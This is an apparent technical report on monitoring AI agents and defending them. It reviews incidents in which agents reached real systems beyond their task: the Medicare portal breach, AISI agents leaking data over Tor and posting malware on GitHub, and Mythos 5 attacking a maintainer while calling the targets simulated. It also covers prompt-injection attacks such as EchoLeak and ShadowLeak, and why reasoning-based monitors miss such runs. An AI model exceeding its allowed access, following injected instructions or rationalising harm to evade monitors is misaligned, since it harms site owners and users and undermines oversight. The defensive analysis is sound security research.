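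### Half the evidence on each side

A web server normally records the address a request came from, the time, the page requested and whether the server delivered it. The operator's trace records the same request from the side that sent it.

| Question | Site owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent's task? | Unknown | In the command |
| What did it request? | In the server log, if the owner keeps one | In the tool calls |
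| Why did it request this? | Unknown | Perhaps in the agent's reasoning text |
| Was the material meant to be public? | Known | Often a guess from how the site responded |
| Did it do the same elsewhere? | Unknown | In the rest of the trace and in other runs |

The Medicare case shows how little evidence a single site owner may have. The agent had no account or password for the portal, so there was no login to monitor. Information Age reports that before turning to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare portal also refused its request at first, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Each organisation could at best have recorded a few odd requests from an unknown visitor, and public websites routinely refuse requests. OpenAI's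 trace would have shown the whole sequence, from the research question through both refusals to the internal files.

Australian officials said the agent's contact with three other government websites involved only authorised access to public information. That is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, unless the institute was not one of the three or the officials counted only successful access. A refused request does no damage, but this one came shortly before a breach at another agency, which had no way of knowing about the refusal.

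Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them. AISI, too, had to notify GitHub, which then confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

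The operator has the fuller evidence, but it is useful only if somebody looks at it. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare run from June, and AISI's transcripts had been accumulating for about three days before the Tor alert gave anyone a reason to read them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that testers preserve both network records and transcripts during a run to identify a violation promptly. Testers need both because a reviewer can use a network alert to decide which of many transcripts to open first.

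### Why Tor stood out and GitHub did not

Network monitoring worked at AISI because the destination was unusual. Tor sends traffic through a chain of relays, and the addresses of most relays are public, so the addresses in a flow record are often enough to recognise a Tor connection. Few research machines have an ordinary reason to use Tor, so an alarm for Tor connections should produce few false positives.

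GitHub was an ordinary destination because AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, many of which are on GitHub. The traffic is encrypted, so downloading a tool and submitting malware can leave much the same flow record. If every run contacted GitHub, an alarm for such contact would have flagged all 122 runs to find the 10 harmful ones, a precision of about 8%.

The alarm would also have missed the same malicious code if the agent had put it on GitHub over a normal connection. It did not reveal the full extent of the problem, which AISI established only by reviewing all the runs with automated transcript scans and manual analysis. For example, one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found its instructions and reused its accounts. In a flow log, this activity would look like more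 visits to GitHub.

A company can decrypt and inspect its own agents' web traffic, which narrows the gap between network and behavioural monitoring. A rule against posting anything to GitHub, which suits a test in which agents only need to download, would have caught the malicious code when the agent submitted it. The rule would not work for an agent whose job is to submit code. Monitoring that agent requires knowing which project it was told to work on.

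The Medicare destination was even less suspicious. An agent researching medical spending in Australia should visit a website with Medicare statistics, and a reviewer with a list of the sites it contacted would probably have approved this one. But the agent then requested the server's program files, which a question about spending does not call for. To recognise that, a monitor would have to read the requests and compare them with the task.

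### How much faster a monitor can be

OpenAI has since reported a much shorter detection time. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet, and OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, has other models examine its reasoning and tool use, and can send an AI agent to read the full transcript.

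| Incident | Activity began | What first alerted the operator | Delay | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Retrospective review of runs | Up to 54 days | OpenAI told the site owner 29 days later |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | Data leaving through Tor | About 3 days | AISI stopped the runs within an hour |
| OpenAI training run | September | Live monitoring of the run | Up to 15 minutes | A person began to review the alert 3 minutes later |

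The comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it is. The 15 minutes are OpenAI's own figure for one incident that it chose to publish, and the table would not include incidents that its monitoring missed. The new system also had an easier task, because any contact with the internet is a violation if a run should have no internet access. A monitor at AISI would have had to judge what agents did with access they were supposed to have.

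Both organisations have since reduced the number of destinations that count as normal for their agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, calls training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach and says the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says it had introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring and could resume most of its testing. When only a short list of sites is permitted, even a simple network rule can detect an agent that tries to go elsewhere, though not one that misuses a site on the list.

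### Searching old runs, and what their reasoning hides

Both operators have searched their archives. The OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare incident found activity on several Australian government websites and services, and the Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. After its own incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Software has to process most of the material at that scale, so the results depend on its criteria for evidence of wrongdoing.

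AISI's later investigation gives a reason to doubt searches that rely on an agent's reasoning text. During the attack on the open-source project, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid grounds for such claims. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would classify the attack as part of the exercise.

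The investigators also had several models continue the attack from a summary of the original run, in a simulation with no internet access. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A search for such reasoning would therefore have missed at least four in ten of each model's attacking runs.

Asking the model directly helped only partly. Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope only after the summary included about four added pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. When it continued the task with the same information, it kept attacking. Monitoring that relied on its answer would have wrongly predicted that it would stop.

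These are simulations of one incident, and the investigators caution that the models may have recognised some of them as tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a real incident at Anthropic. The company found that its monitor, which reviews runs after they have ended, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified what it did. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties such monitors rely on are weakening. The tool calls are harder to explain away, provided the log is accurate, because they show that Mythos 5's requests went to the real GitHub, whatever it wrote about simulated people.

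## Tracking data flows: the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak

An accurate log of tool calls shows where an agent sent content, but recognising a leak also requires knowing where the content came from. That was the difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search a user's mailbox and the organisation's files to answer questions. An outsider who sent an employee one email could get Copilot to pass internal information to an address outside the company.

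### From an email to an outside address

The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack path. The attacker's email contained a prompt injection, which Copilot followed after retrieving the email. Copilot then collected internal data from outside that email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

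EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw, meaning the employee did not have to do anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. Copilot put data from the inbox into a link, and the data left the company only if the user clicked on it.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers. The evidence for the attack therefore comes from a researchers' demonstration, and there are no victims' logs to examine. The records in this table are inferred from what such logs usually contain.

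| Stage | Likely conventional record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives from outside | Mail log: sender, recipient, time, accepted | The instruction in the text |
| Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | Access log: reading within the employee's permissions | The link between the email and the search |
| Copilot writes internal data into a web address | None in the login or network logs | The whole step |
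| A request goes to that address | Web or flow log, if the request crosses the company's network: destination, time, bytes | The origin of the data in the request |

An analyst with all these logs could notice that Copilot had read some files shortly before a connection to an unfamiliar server. But employees read files and open unfamiliar web pages all day, so a SIEM rule for that combination would fire constantly.

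The last record may not exist. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, let an attacker use a crafted email to make the agent send them data from a connected Gmail account. The request came from the servers that ran the agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that it could therefore be absent from the user's browser and from the monitoring software on company computers.

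### Labels, sources and destinations

Data-flow monitoring records where information came from and checks whether it may go where the agent is sending it. It works in four steps:

1. **Label the data at its source.** When a tool reads a file or an email, the software around the agent attaches a data label, such as "confidential". It can often derive the label from existing information. For an email, for example, it can take the sender and the recipients as the people allowed to read it.
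2. **Carry the label through each tool call.** If the agent passes a confidential file to a translation program, the translation is also confidential.
3. **Combine the labels when data are mixed.** A summary of one public and one confidential document is confidential.
4. **Compare the result with the destination.** Before the agent sends anything, the software looks up what the recipient, folder or web address may receive.

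The rule for the last step goes back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which Dorothy Denning published in 1976, eleven years before her paper on intrusion detection. Data may flow to a destination only if its label is no higher than the destination's clearance:

label(data) ≤ clearance(destination)

If the levels are ordered public < internal < confidential, an internal memo may go into a confidential folder, but a confidential memo may not go to a public website.

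In practice, labels cannot always be ranked in a single order. Payroll data and legal advice may both be secret, but neither ranks above the other. Denning's model handles this with a lattice, a set of labels where any two share a lowest label that is at least as high as both. A report that draws on both kinds of data gets the label "payroll and legal", and it may go only to people cleared for both.

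A label can also be a list of permitted readers, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both. An email containing that text passes the check only if every recipient is on the shortened list.

The harm in the invoice agent's case came from an outsider's text that influenced what the agent did. Confidentiality labels would not have protected the supplier register, because no secret left the company. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as from content. Each piece of data therefore also gets a label for trustworthiness. These labels combine in the opposite direction from confidentiality labels, so a mixture is only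 as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. A sensitive action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the request rests on trusted data.

EchoLeak would have broken both rules. Confidential data was going to an address with no clearance for it, and an untrusted email had prompted the request. Either check could have stopped the leak if Copilot had carried accurate labels from the mailbox to the outgoing request. The confidentiality rule is more robust here because it limits the damage even if an attacker already controls the agent's decisions.

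### The invoice run with labels

In the invented example from the accounts department, a sentence planted in an invoice led the agent to change Northgate Paper's bank account. Suppose the company labels the clerk's commands and the supplier register as trusted, and all incoming mail as untrusted.

| Step in the faulty run | Label of the new data | Combined label so far | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
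| Receive the clerk's command | Internal, trusted | Internal, trusted | None needed |
| Read the message with the invoice | Internal, untrusted | Internal, untrusted | None needed |
| Look up Northgate Paper | Confidential, trusted | Confidential, untrusted | None needed |
| Change the account to 9027 | (no new data) | Confidential, untrusted | Confidentiality passes; trust fails |

The confidentiality check passes because the register is allowed to hold confidential data, but the change fails because the register accepts only changes based on trusted data.

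However, applying the same rule this way would also stop the normal run. The agent has to read the invoice before it can draft the payment, so every invoice payment depends on untrusted data and would be blocked.

Labelling each value separately solves most of the problem. The amount of €2,480 comes from the invoice and is untrusted, while the account ending in 3310 comes from the register and is trusted. The company can then require a trusted account number for every payment but accept an untrusted amount, because a manager checks the amount before approving the draft. The normal run passes, but in the faulty run 9027 comes from the invoice, so the agent cannot write it into the register. Even if the change got through, 9027 would still be untrusted when the agent tried to pay it, as long as the register stored labels with its entries.

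This check doesn't depend on why the agent made the change, so it would also catch the agent that copies the invoice's account number into the register as a shortcut to clear an error message. But it would miss the agent that confuses Northgate Paper with Northgate Packaging, because both account numbers come from the trusted register. It would also miss the clerk who asks for the account to be switched to a friend's, because his commands are trusted. If Northgate Paper really had changed banks and announced it by email, the check would block the legitimate update until somebody confirmed it.

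### Why pattern matching misses a paraphrase

Data loss prevention software, which looks for recognisably sensitive material, can miss information that an agent has reworded. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo that says "We will close the Leeds plant in March and cut 340 jobs", and then writes to an outside supplier, "Expect lower orders from Yorkshire after the winter." The email shares no number, name or phrase with the memo, so the software has no pattern to match. A data label would still mark the email as confidential, because the agent had read the memo first.

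However, the label would also mark an email in which the agent only thanked the supplier for a calendar. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that combines the two approaches. It uses labels to determine which protected records could have influenced a message, then gives those records to a checker along with the message. The checker can look for paraphrases, partial deletions and coded references, which a classifier that receives only the outgoing text cannot recognise.

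Pattern matching does not depend on the data's history, so it works on an email that an employee typed by hand and on files from programs that do not support labels. A data-flow monitor covers only the tools that carry labels, so a company that replaced pattern matching with data-flow monitoring would lose some protection.

### Three systems for agents

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. Researchers attack the agent with prompt injections, then count how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

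**FIDES**, from Microsoft, attaches both kinds of label and checks them in ordinary program code before each tool call. The algorithm that Costa and colleagues published places this check outside the language model, although *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* claims that the model does all of FIDES's policy enforcement.

FIDES also hides untrusted data from the model that plans the steps. In the invoice example, the planning model would receive a placeholder instead of the message. It could pass the placeholder to other tools, or use a separate model without tools to extract the amount. The planted sentence could still cause that separate model to report a wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step to the plan.

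Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after reading them. Among the cases they reclassified across all the systems tested, some attacks had altered a text without changing the agent's steps or breaking a confidentiality rule.

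The way the researchers labelled the data makes the zero less impressive. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks when nobody attacked it, while FIDES with its checks completed 50%. The drop was largest in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, which is close to an invoice agent's usual work. FIDES blocked these tasks as designed. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES came within 6.3% of the unprotected agent, but that comparison left the policy checks off. Costa and colleagues do not report the added time or expense, though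 they note that the calls to the separate model increase both.

**CaMeL**, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. One model receives only the user's command and writes a short Python program containing every step and branch. Another model, which has no tools, processes the emails and files. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which data, and checks the security policies at each tool call. Text in an email can influence which branch the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

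Results for CaMeL vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo and adds that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. When the developers of the rival system AgentArmor tested CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48% of its tasks, compared with 73% without protection.

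Results on newer attacks are more mixed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, with a recent model, none of the selected older benchmark attacks worked even without a defence, so blocking them is now weak evidence that a defence works. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injections, let through 7.5% of attacks but completed 90% of the tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, too few for small differences to mean much, but the gap in completed tasks is too large to dismiss for that reason.

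*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable reduction in attacks from a control modelled on CaMeL, but it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation for agents that work through a command shell. The result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, but it suggests that a company cannot assume a partial copy will give the same protection.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL protected each of three agents. A coordinating agent got data on job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The summary contained a planted instruction and lost its label at the handover. The messaging agent received the instruction as part of its command, which it trusted by default, and sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

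In a larger test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted data through a separate channel. The data-flow policies were switched off in all these runs, so the results measure the effect of separating planning from reading, not the effect of the labels.

**AgentArmor**, from ByteDance, analyses an agent's trace without changing the agent. Before each tool call, it turns the trace into a graph of the data and instructions each step depends on. It then assigns confidentiality and trust labels and checks that no arrow in the graph leads from a higher confidentiality level to a lower one, or from less trusted data to more trusted data. An ordinary agent doesn't record which email led to which tool call, so AgentArmor uses a language model to infer this.

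Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that AgentArmor reduced successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while completed tasks fell only from 73% to 72%. In a separate test with GPT-4o, its recall was 93% and its false positive rate about 2%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, recall was 85% and the false positive rate 8%. Recall dropped to 40% for attacks placed in texts that the user had told the agent to follow, such as a file of notices from a landlord. AgentArmor can forbid agents from following such texts, but it then blocks legitimate tasks of the same kind.

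| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% | Not measured |
| CaMeL, Wang and colleagues | 41% → 0% | 73% → 48% | Runtime of 46.7 seconds |
| AgentArmor, Wang and colleagues | 41% → 3% | 73% → 72% | Runtime of 20.9 seconds |

Building the graph and checking the labels took three quarters of AgentArmor's runtime, and building the graph alone used about 13,600 tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for. AgentArmor has the best balance in the table, but its developers ran the comparison. Its protection also depends on a model's guess about what influenced what, so an attacker who can mislead that model can get past the check. FIDES and CaMeL track labels in program code, so an attacker cannot remove a label with persuasive text, but they make the agent worse at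 its tasks.

### When everything becomes confidential

Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file in the morning and drafts a lunch invitation to a supplier in the afternoon. The tracking software cannot determine which parts of its input a language model used, so to be cautious it labels everything the model writes afterwards as confidential and flags the invitation. Researchers call this over-labelling "label creep". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

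*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduces a rival system called NeuroTaint, measured the effect on FIDES. In 140 scenarios where the data in question did not influence what the agent sent, FIDES wrongly flagged 94 (67%) and NeuroTaint flagged one. This is a competitor's test, and FIDES did better in another 14 scenarios, where several sources covered similar topics. It raised nine false alarms in those, and NeuroTaint raised 14.

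Even a system with too many labels can miss leaks. FIDES missed 23 of 40 indirect flows, in which secret data affects the agent's choice of steps without appearing in any message. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program requests a web page a secret number of times, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number. Costa and colleagues deliberately left these flows out, because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

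Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Keep the data out of the model's input.** FIDES's placeholders do this. If the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text, the separate model can be limited to answering yes or no. "Does this email ask for a meeting?" then reveals a single bit, too little to carry an instruction.
- **Label only what had an influence.** *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent with a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the excess labels, at a miss rate of 3.9% of runs.
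- **Divide the work among agents.** If one agent handles all the salary data, another can write to suppliers without ever acquiring the label.
- **Lower the label by an explicit decision.** A person or a fixed rule can declare that a particular text no longer needs protection. Specialists call this declassification.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, examined how much it helps to divide work among agents. They simulated groups of agents, without a language model, on thousands of random tasks and measured the share of tool calls that ended up labelled sensitive. The share was highest when a coordinator relayed everything, because the coordinator picked up every label that passed through it. Connecting agents directly lowered the share, as did assigning the sensitive tools to a few of them.

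Using more agents also reduced over-labelling but added connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections, and twenty have 190. Even in the ideal arrangement, many harmless calls were labelled sensitive, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is necessary. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, regards safe automatic rules for declassification as an open problem.

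People can make these decisions only if there are few of them. An employee who has to approve every email to a supplier will soon approve them without reading them. The manager in the invoice example cannot catch the fraud even by reading carefully, because the approval request leaves out the changed account. A useful request would show that the account number came from an email.

### Raising an alert or blocking the flow

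When a label fails the check, the software can raise an alert and let the data through, or it can block the tool call. The check is the same in both cases, but a false alert takes up some of an analyst's time, while a false block stops somebody's work.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with its policy checks on and off. The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 21 to zero, but they also lowered the share of completed tasks, by between 4.5 percentage points in office work and 16.2 points in Slack. A company that only raised alerts would still complete those tasks, but its staff would have to catch the 21 attacks themselves.

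FIDES blocks only the individual call and reports this to the model, which can then try another way to finish the task. AgentArmor stops the whole run. In the GPT-4o test, agents running under AgentArmor completed 72% of tasks without an attack and 48% during one. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use planted text to stop a company's agents from working.

Blocking is the better choice for a leak like EchoLeak, because the data leaves in a single request and an alert a minute later would come too late to stop it. For the draft payment to Northgate Paper, an alert is enough if it reaches the manager before they approve the payment, because the money doesn't move until then. Tallam and Miller propose a similar division for CaMeL. Reading public data would need only a basic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they depend on untrusted data,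 and irreversible or external actions would need the full checks and a strong form of approval. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it.

Blocking also works only if somebody has already set the right labels and clearances. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that constraints depend on people predicting failures, and that monitoring is needed for the failures they don't predict. If an employee saves the memo on the Leeds plant without a label, no check will stop the email to the supplier. But if the company also records the source of each outgoing message, an investigator who later finds the mistake can look up every message that drew on the memo.

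## Detecting workflow changes: TraceAegis and its predecessors

A check on data flow fails if nobody has labelled the data. Another kind of monitoring needs no labels because it tracks which steps an agent takes and in what order. The monitor learns from past runs how a task normally goes, then flags workflow deviations, which are runs whose steps, order or relations between steps differ from the norm. Security researchers tried this on ordinary programs thirty years ago, and some of the difficulties they met also affect monitors for agents.

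### Short sequences of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues treated the order of these calls as a program's signature in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They wanted a computer equivalent of the immune system's ability to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones.

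Their method is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a normal run of a program makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The software slides a window of four calls along the list and records which calls follow which, and at what distance, such as *read* directly after *open*. If the fourth call in a later run is *open* instead of *mmap*, the run contains four pairs that the software has never recorded, such as *open* directly followed by *open*. A run of eight calls has 18 pairs with a window of four, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

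Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, so sendmail's normal behaviour was much more regular than they had expected. Other programs were easy to distinguish from sendmail because 5% to 32% of their pairs did not occur in its record.

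Attacks stood out less. With a window of eleven system calls, two kinds of attack on sendmail had mismatch rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, but a third had only 0.3%. A forwarding loop between two mailboxes, a fault that involved no attacker, had a rate of 2.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch the third attack would also have raised an alarm for the loop.

The method ignores the values passed in each call, so it records that a program opened a file but not which file. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss attacks in which the program makes only its usual calls, as well as intruders who use another person's account. They thought it would work for many programs because most program code never changes and makes its calls at fixed places in the code. That reason does not apply to AI agents, because a language model chooses each step during the run. Two correct runs of the same task can therefore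 differ, and the monitor has to accept both.

The same research group later built a version that also responds to unusual behaviour. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) describes an extension to Linux that slows a program down when its sequence of calls becomes unusual. This is a middle course between raising an alert and blocking the program, since a false alarm only delays the program.

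### How surprising is a step?

In the 1996 method, a pair that occurred once counts as just as normal as one that occurred a million times. Forrest and colleagues suggested taking frequency into account with a Markov chain, a model that gives each possible next step a probability. A monitor can then score every transition from one step to the next by its surprise, measured in bits:

surprise = −log₂ P(next step | current step)

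A transition that happens 90% of the time scores about 0.15 bits, and one that happens once in 1,000 times scores about 10 bits.

Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier example has completed 1,000 runs. After looking up the supplier, it drafted the payment in 900 runs, edited the supplier register in 90 (usually to update an address), asked the clerk a question in 9, and converted a foreign currency in 1. Suppose also that it drafted the payment after the conversion, which gives that transition a probability of 100%, and that every other transition has a probability of 90%. The monitor raises an alert if any single transition scores more than 8 bits.

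| Run | Step after the look-up | Surprise of that step | Surprise of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal payment | Draft the payment | 0.15 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Genuine invoice in Swiss francs | Convert the currency | 10.0 bits | 10.4 bits |
| Faulty run with the planted sentence | Edit the register | 3.5 bits | 4.1 bits |
| Payment to Northgate Packaging by mistake | Draft the payment | 0.15 bits | 0.6 bits |

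The only alert is for the harmless invoice in Swiss francs. The faulty run passes because the agent often edits the register. The mistaken payment gets the same score as a correct one because the steps are the same and only the supplier differs.

What the monitor flags depends on what the company counts as a step. If the company counted changes to bank details separately, and only 2 of the 90 edits were of this kind, such a change would score 9 bits and the monitor would flag the faulty run. It would also flag every genuine change of bank, as a SIEM rule for edits to bank details would.

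Adding up the scores of a whole run gives longer runs higher scores, even when they are harmless. A harmless run with 50 ordinary transitions would score 7.6 bits, almost twice as much as the faulty run. Averaging removes this effect of length but also hides a single strange step in a long run. A transition that has never occurred has infinite surprise, so a practical monitor has to assign it a small probability.

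### Comparing a log with a process model

As well as data on how often events occur, a company may have a process model, which describes what should happen. Auditors use conformance checking to compare this model with the log of what people or programs did. According to *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026), a run conforms if it contains every required operation and no forbidden ones.

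Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, use an invented insurance company as an example. Staff handling a high-value claim have to consult an expert before they check liability in detail. The process model is a diagram in which each step consumes tokens left by earlier steps and produces tokens for later ones. If somebody skips the expert, the liability check lacks a token. The software adds the missing token and continues, and at the end an unused token remains at the skipped step. For a single run, the fitness is:

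fitness = ½ × (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining / produced)

Here one of eight consumed tokens was missing and one of eight produced tokens remained, so the fitness is 0.875. A perfect run scores 1. The auditor can also use the locations of the two tokens to identify which step the staff skipped.

The score for a whole log can be misleading. One of the example logs contains 1,459 claims and has a fitness of 0.995. Only 252 of those claims were high-value and required consulting the expert, but the staff skipped the expert in 51 of them, or about one in five. A monitor for agents should therefore score each run separately.

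High fitness can also mean that the model is too permissive. Rozinat and van der Aalst show a model that allows the eight activities in any order, so every log made up of those activities fits it perfectly. They therefore also measure how much behaviour the model allows beyond what occurs in the log.

Alignments have replaced token replay as the leading technique for checking a recorded run against a process model, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026). An alignment matches the run with the most similar one that the model allows and lists the steps that differ. Both techniques need such a model, and few companies have one for what their agents do.

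### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group developed TraceAegis, which derives its model from examples of normal runs. It needs only the tool calls, their results and their order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record, so the agent's instructions and reasoning text can stay private.

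One of the agents in the TraceAegis tests helps patients find the right hospital department. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a triage program to find which departments fit the symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. A monitor that stored whole runs would flag one order if it had recorded only the other.

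TraceAegis avoids this in four steps:

1. **Sort the tools into levels.** Each tool starts at the earliest position where it occurs in any run. An algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs. Orthopaedics comes third in some runs and psychiatry in others, so both end up on level three. Tools on the same level may change places.
2. **Split the runs into units.** The patient's run becomes "keywords, triage, orthopaedics" and "keywords, triage, psychiatry".
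3. **Derive rules.** A language model writes down the conditions under which each unit occurred, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules for the same sequence of tools, so knee pain and arm pain become two accepted reasons for visiting orthopaedics.
4. **Check new runs.** TraceAegis first checks the structure, by comparing each unit with those from past runs. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions fit the rules.

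If the agent contacts a department before fetching the keywords, the run fails the structural check because the steps are in the wrong order. If the agent follows the normal order and contacts the ear, nose and throat department for a patient who reports foot pain, the run passes the structural check but fails the check on meaning, because the symptom does not fit the department.

The check on meaning is fairly lenient. The language model is instructed to count two sets of conditions as a match if at least one item in each is similar, and to accept extra items. This prevents false alarms when a patient mentions something unusual, but an attacker might get past the check by adding a harmful item next to a familiar one.

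In the invoice example, the faulty run would pass the structural check, because editing the register is a familiar step. The result of the second check is harder to predict. TraceAegis takes its conditions from tool calls and their results, which include the text of the invoice. If both earlier changes of bank followed a message announcing a new account, the planted sentence would meet the learned condition. If the language model instead dropped those two cases as outliers when it merged the rules, the check could catch the faulty run, but it would probably also flag genuine changes of bank.

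### What TraceAegis caught

Liu, Ruan and colleagues built a dataset with two scenarios, the hospital agent and an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs contain a sequence not seen before, for example because the user asked the hospital agent to search for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence but with the wrong content. For example, the hospital agent might send a patient with back pain to psychiatry, or the purchasing agent might send a supplier audit request to the equipment division instead of the service division.

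The researchers tested each of five language models first as a baseline, judging the runs alone, and then as part of TraceAegis. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the published scores, which imply that the test contained 300 normal runs per scenario.

| Scenario and model | Recall of the model alone | Recall of TraceAegis | Precision of TraceAegis | False positive rate of TraceAegis |
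|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 93% | 8% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 93% | 72% | 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 94% | 6% |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 35% | 71% | 77% | 22% |

The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.965 for the hospital scenario and 0.936 for the purchasing scenario. The introduction to *TraceAegis* swaps the two scores, but the detailed counts support the figures given here.

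TraceAegis found many more abnormal runs than the same models did alone, but it sometimes raised more false alarms. In the hospital scenario, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged about 6 normal runs when used alone and about 23 as part of TraceAegis. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better without the added structure.

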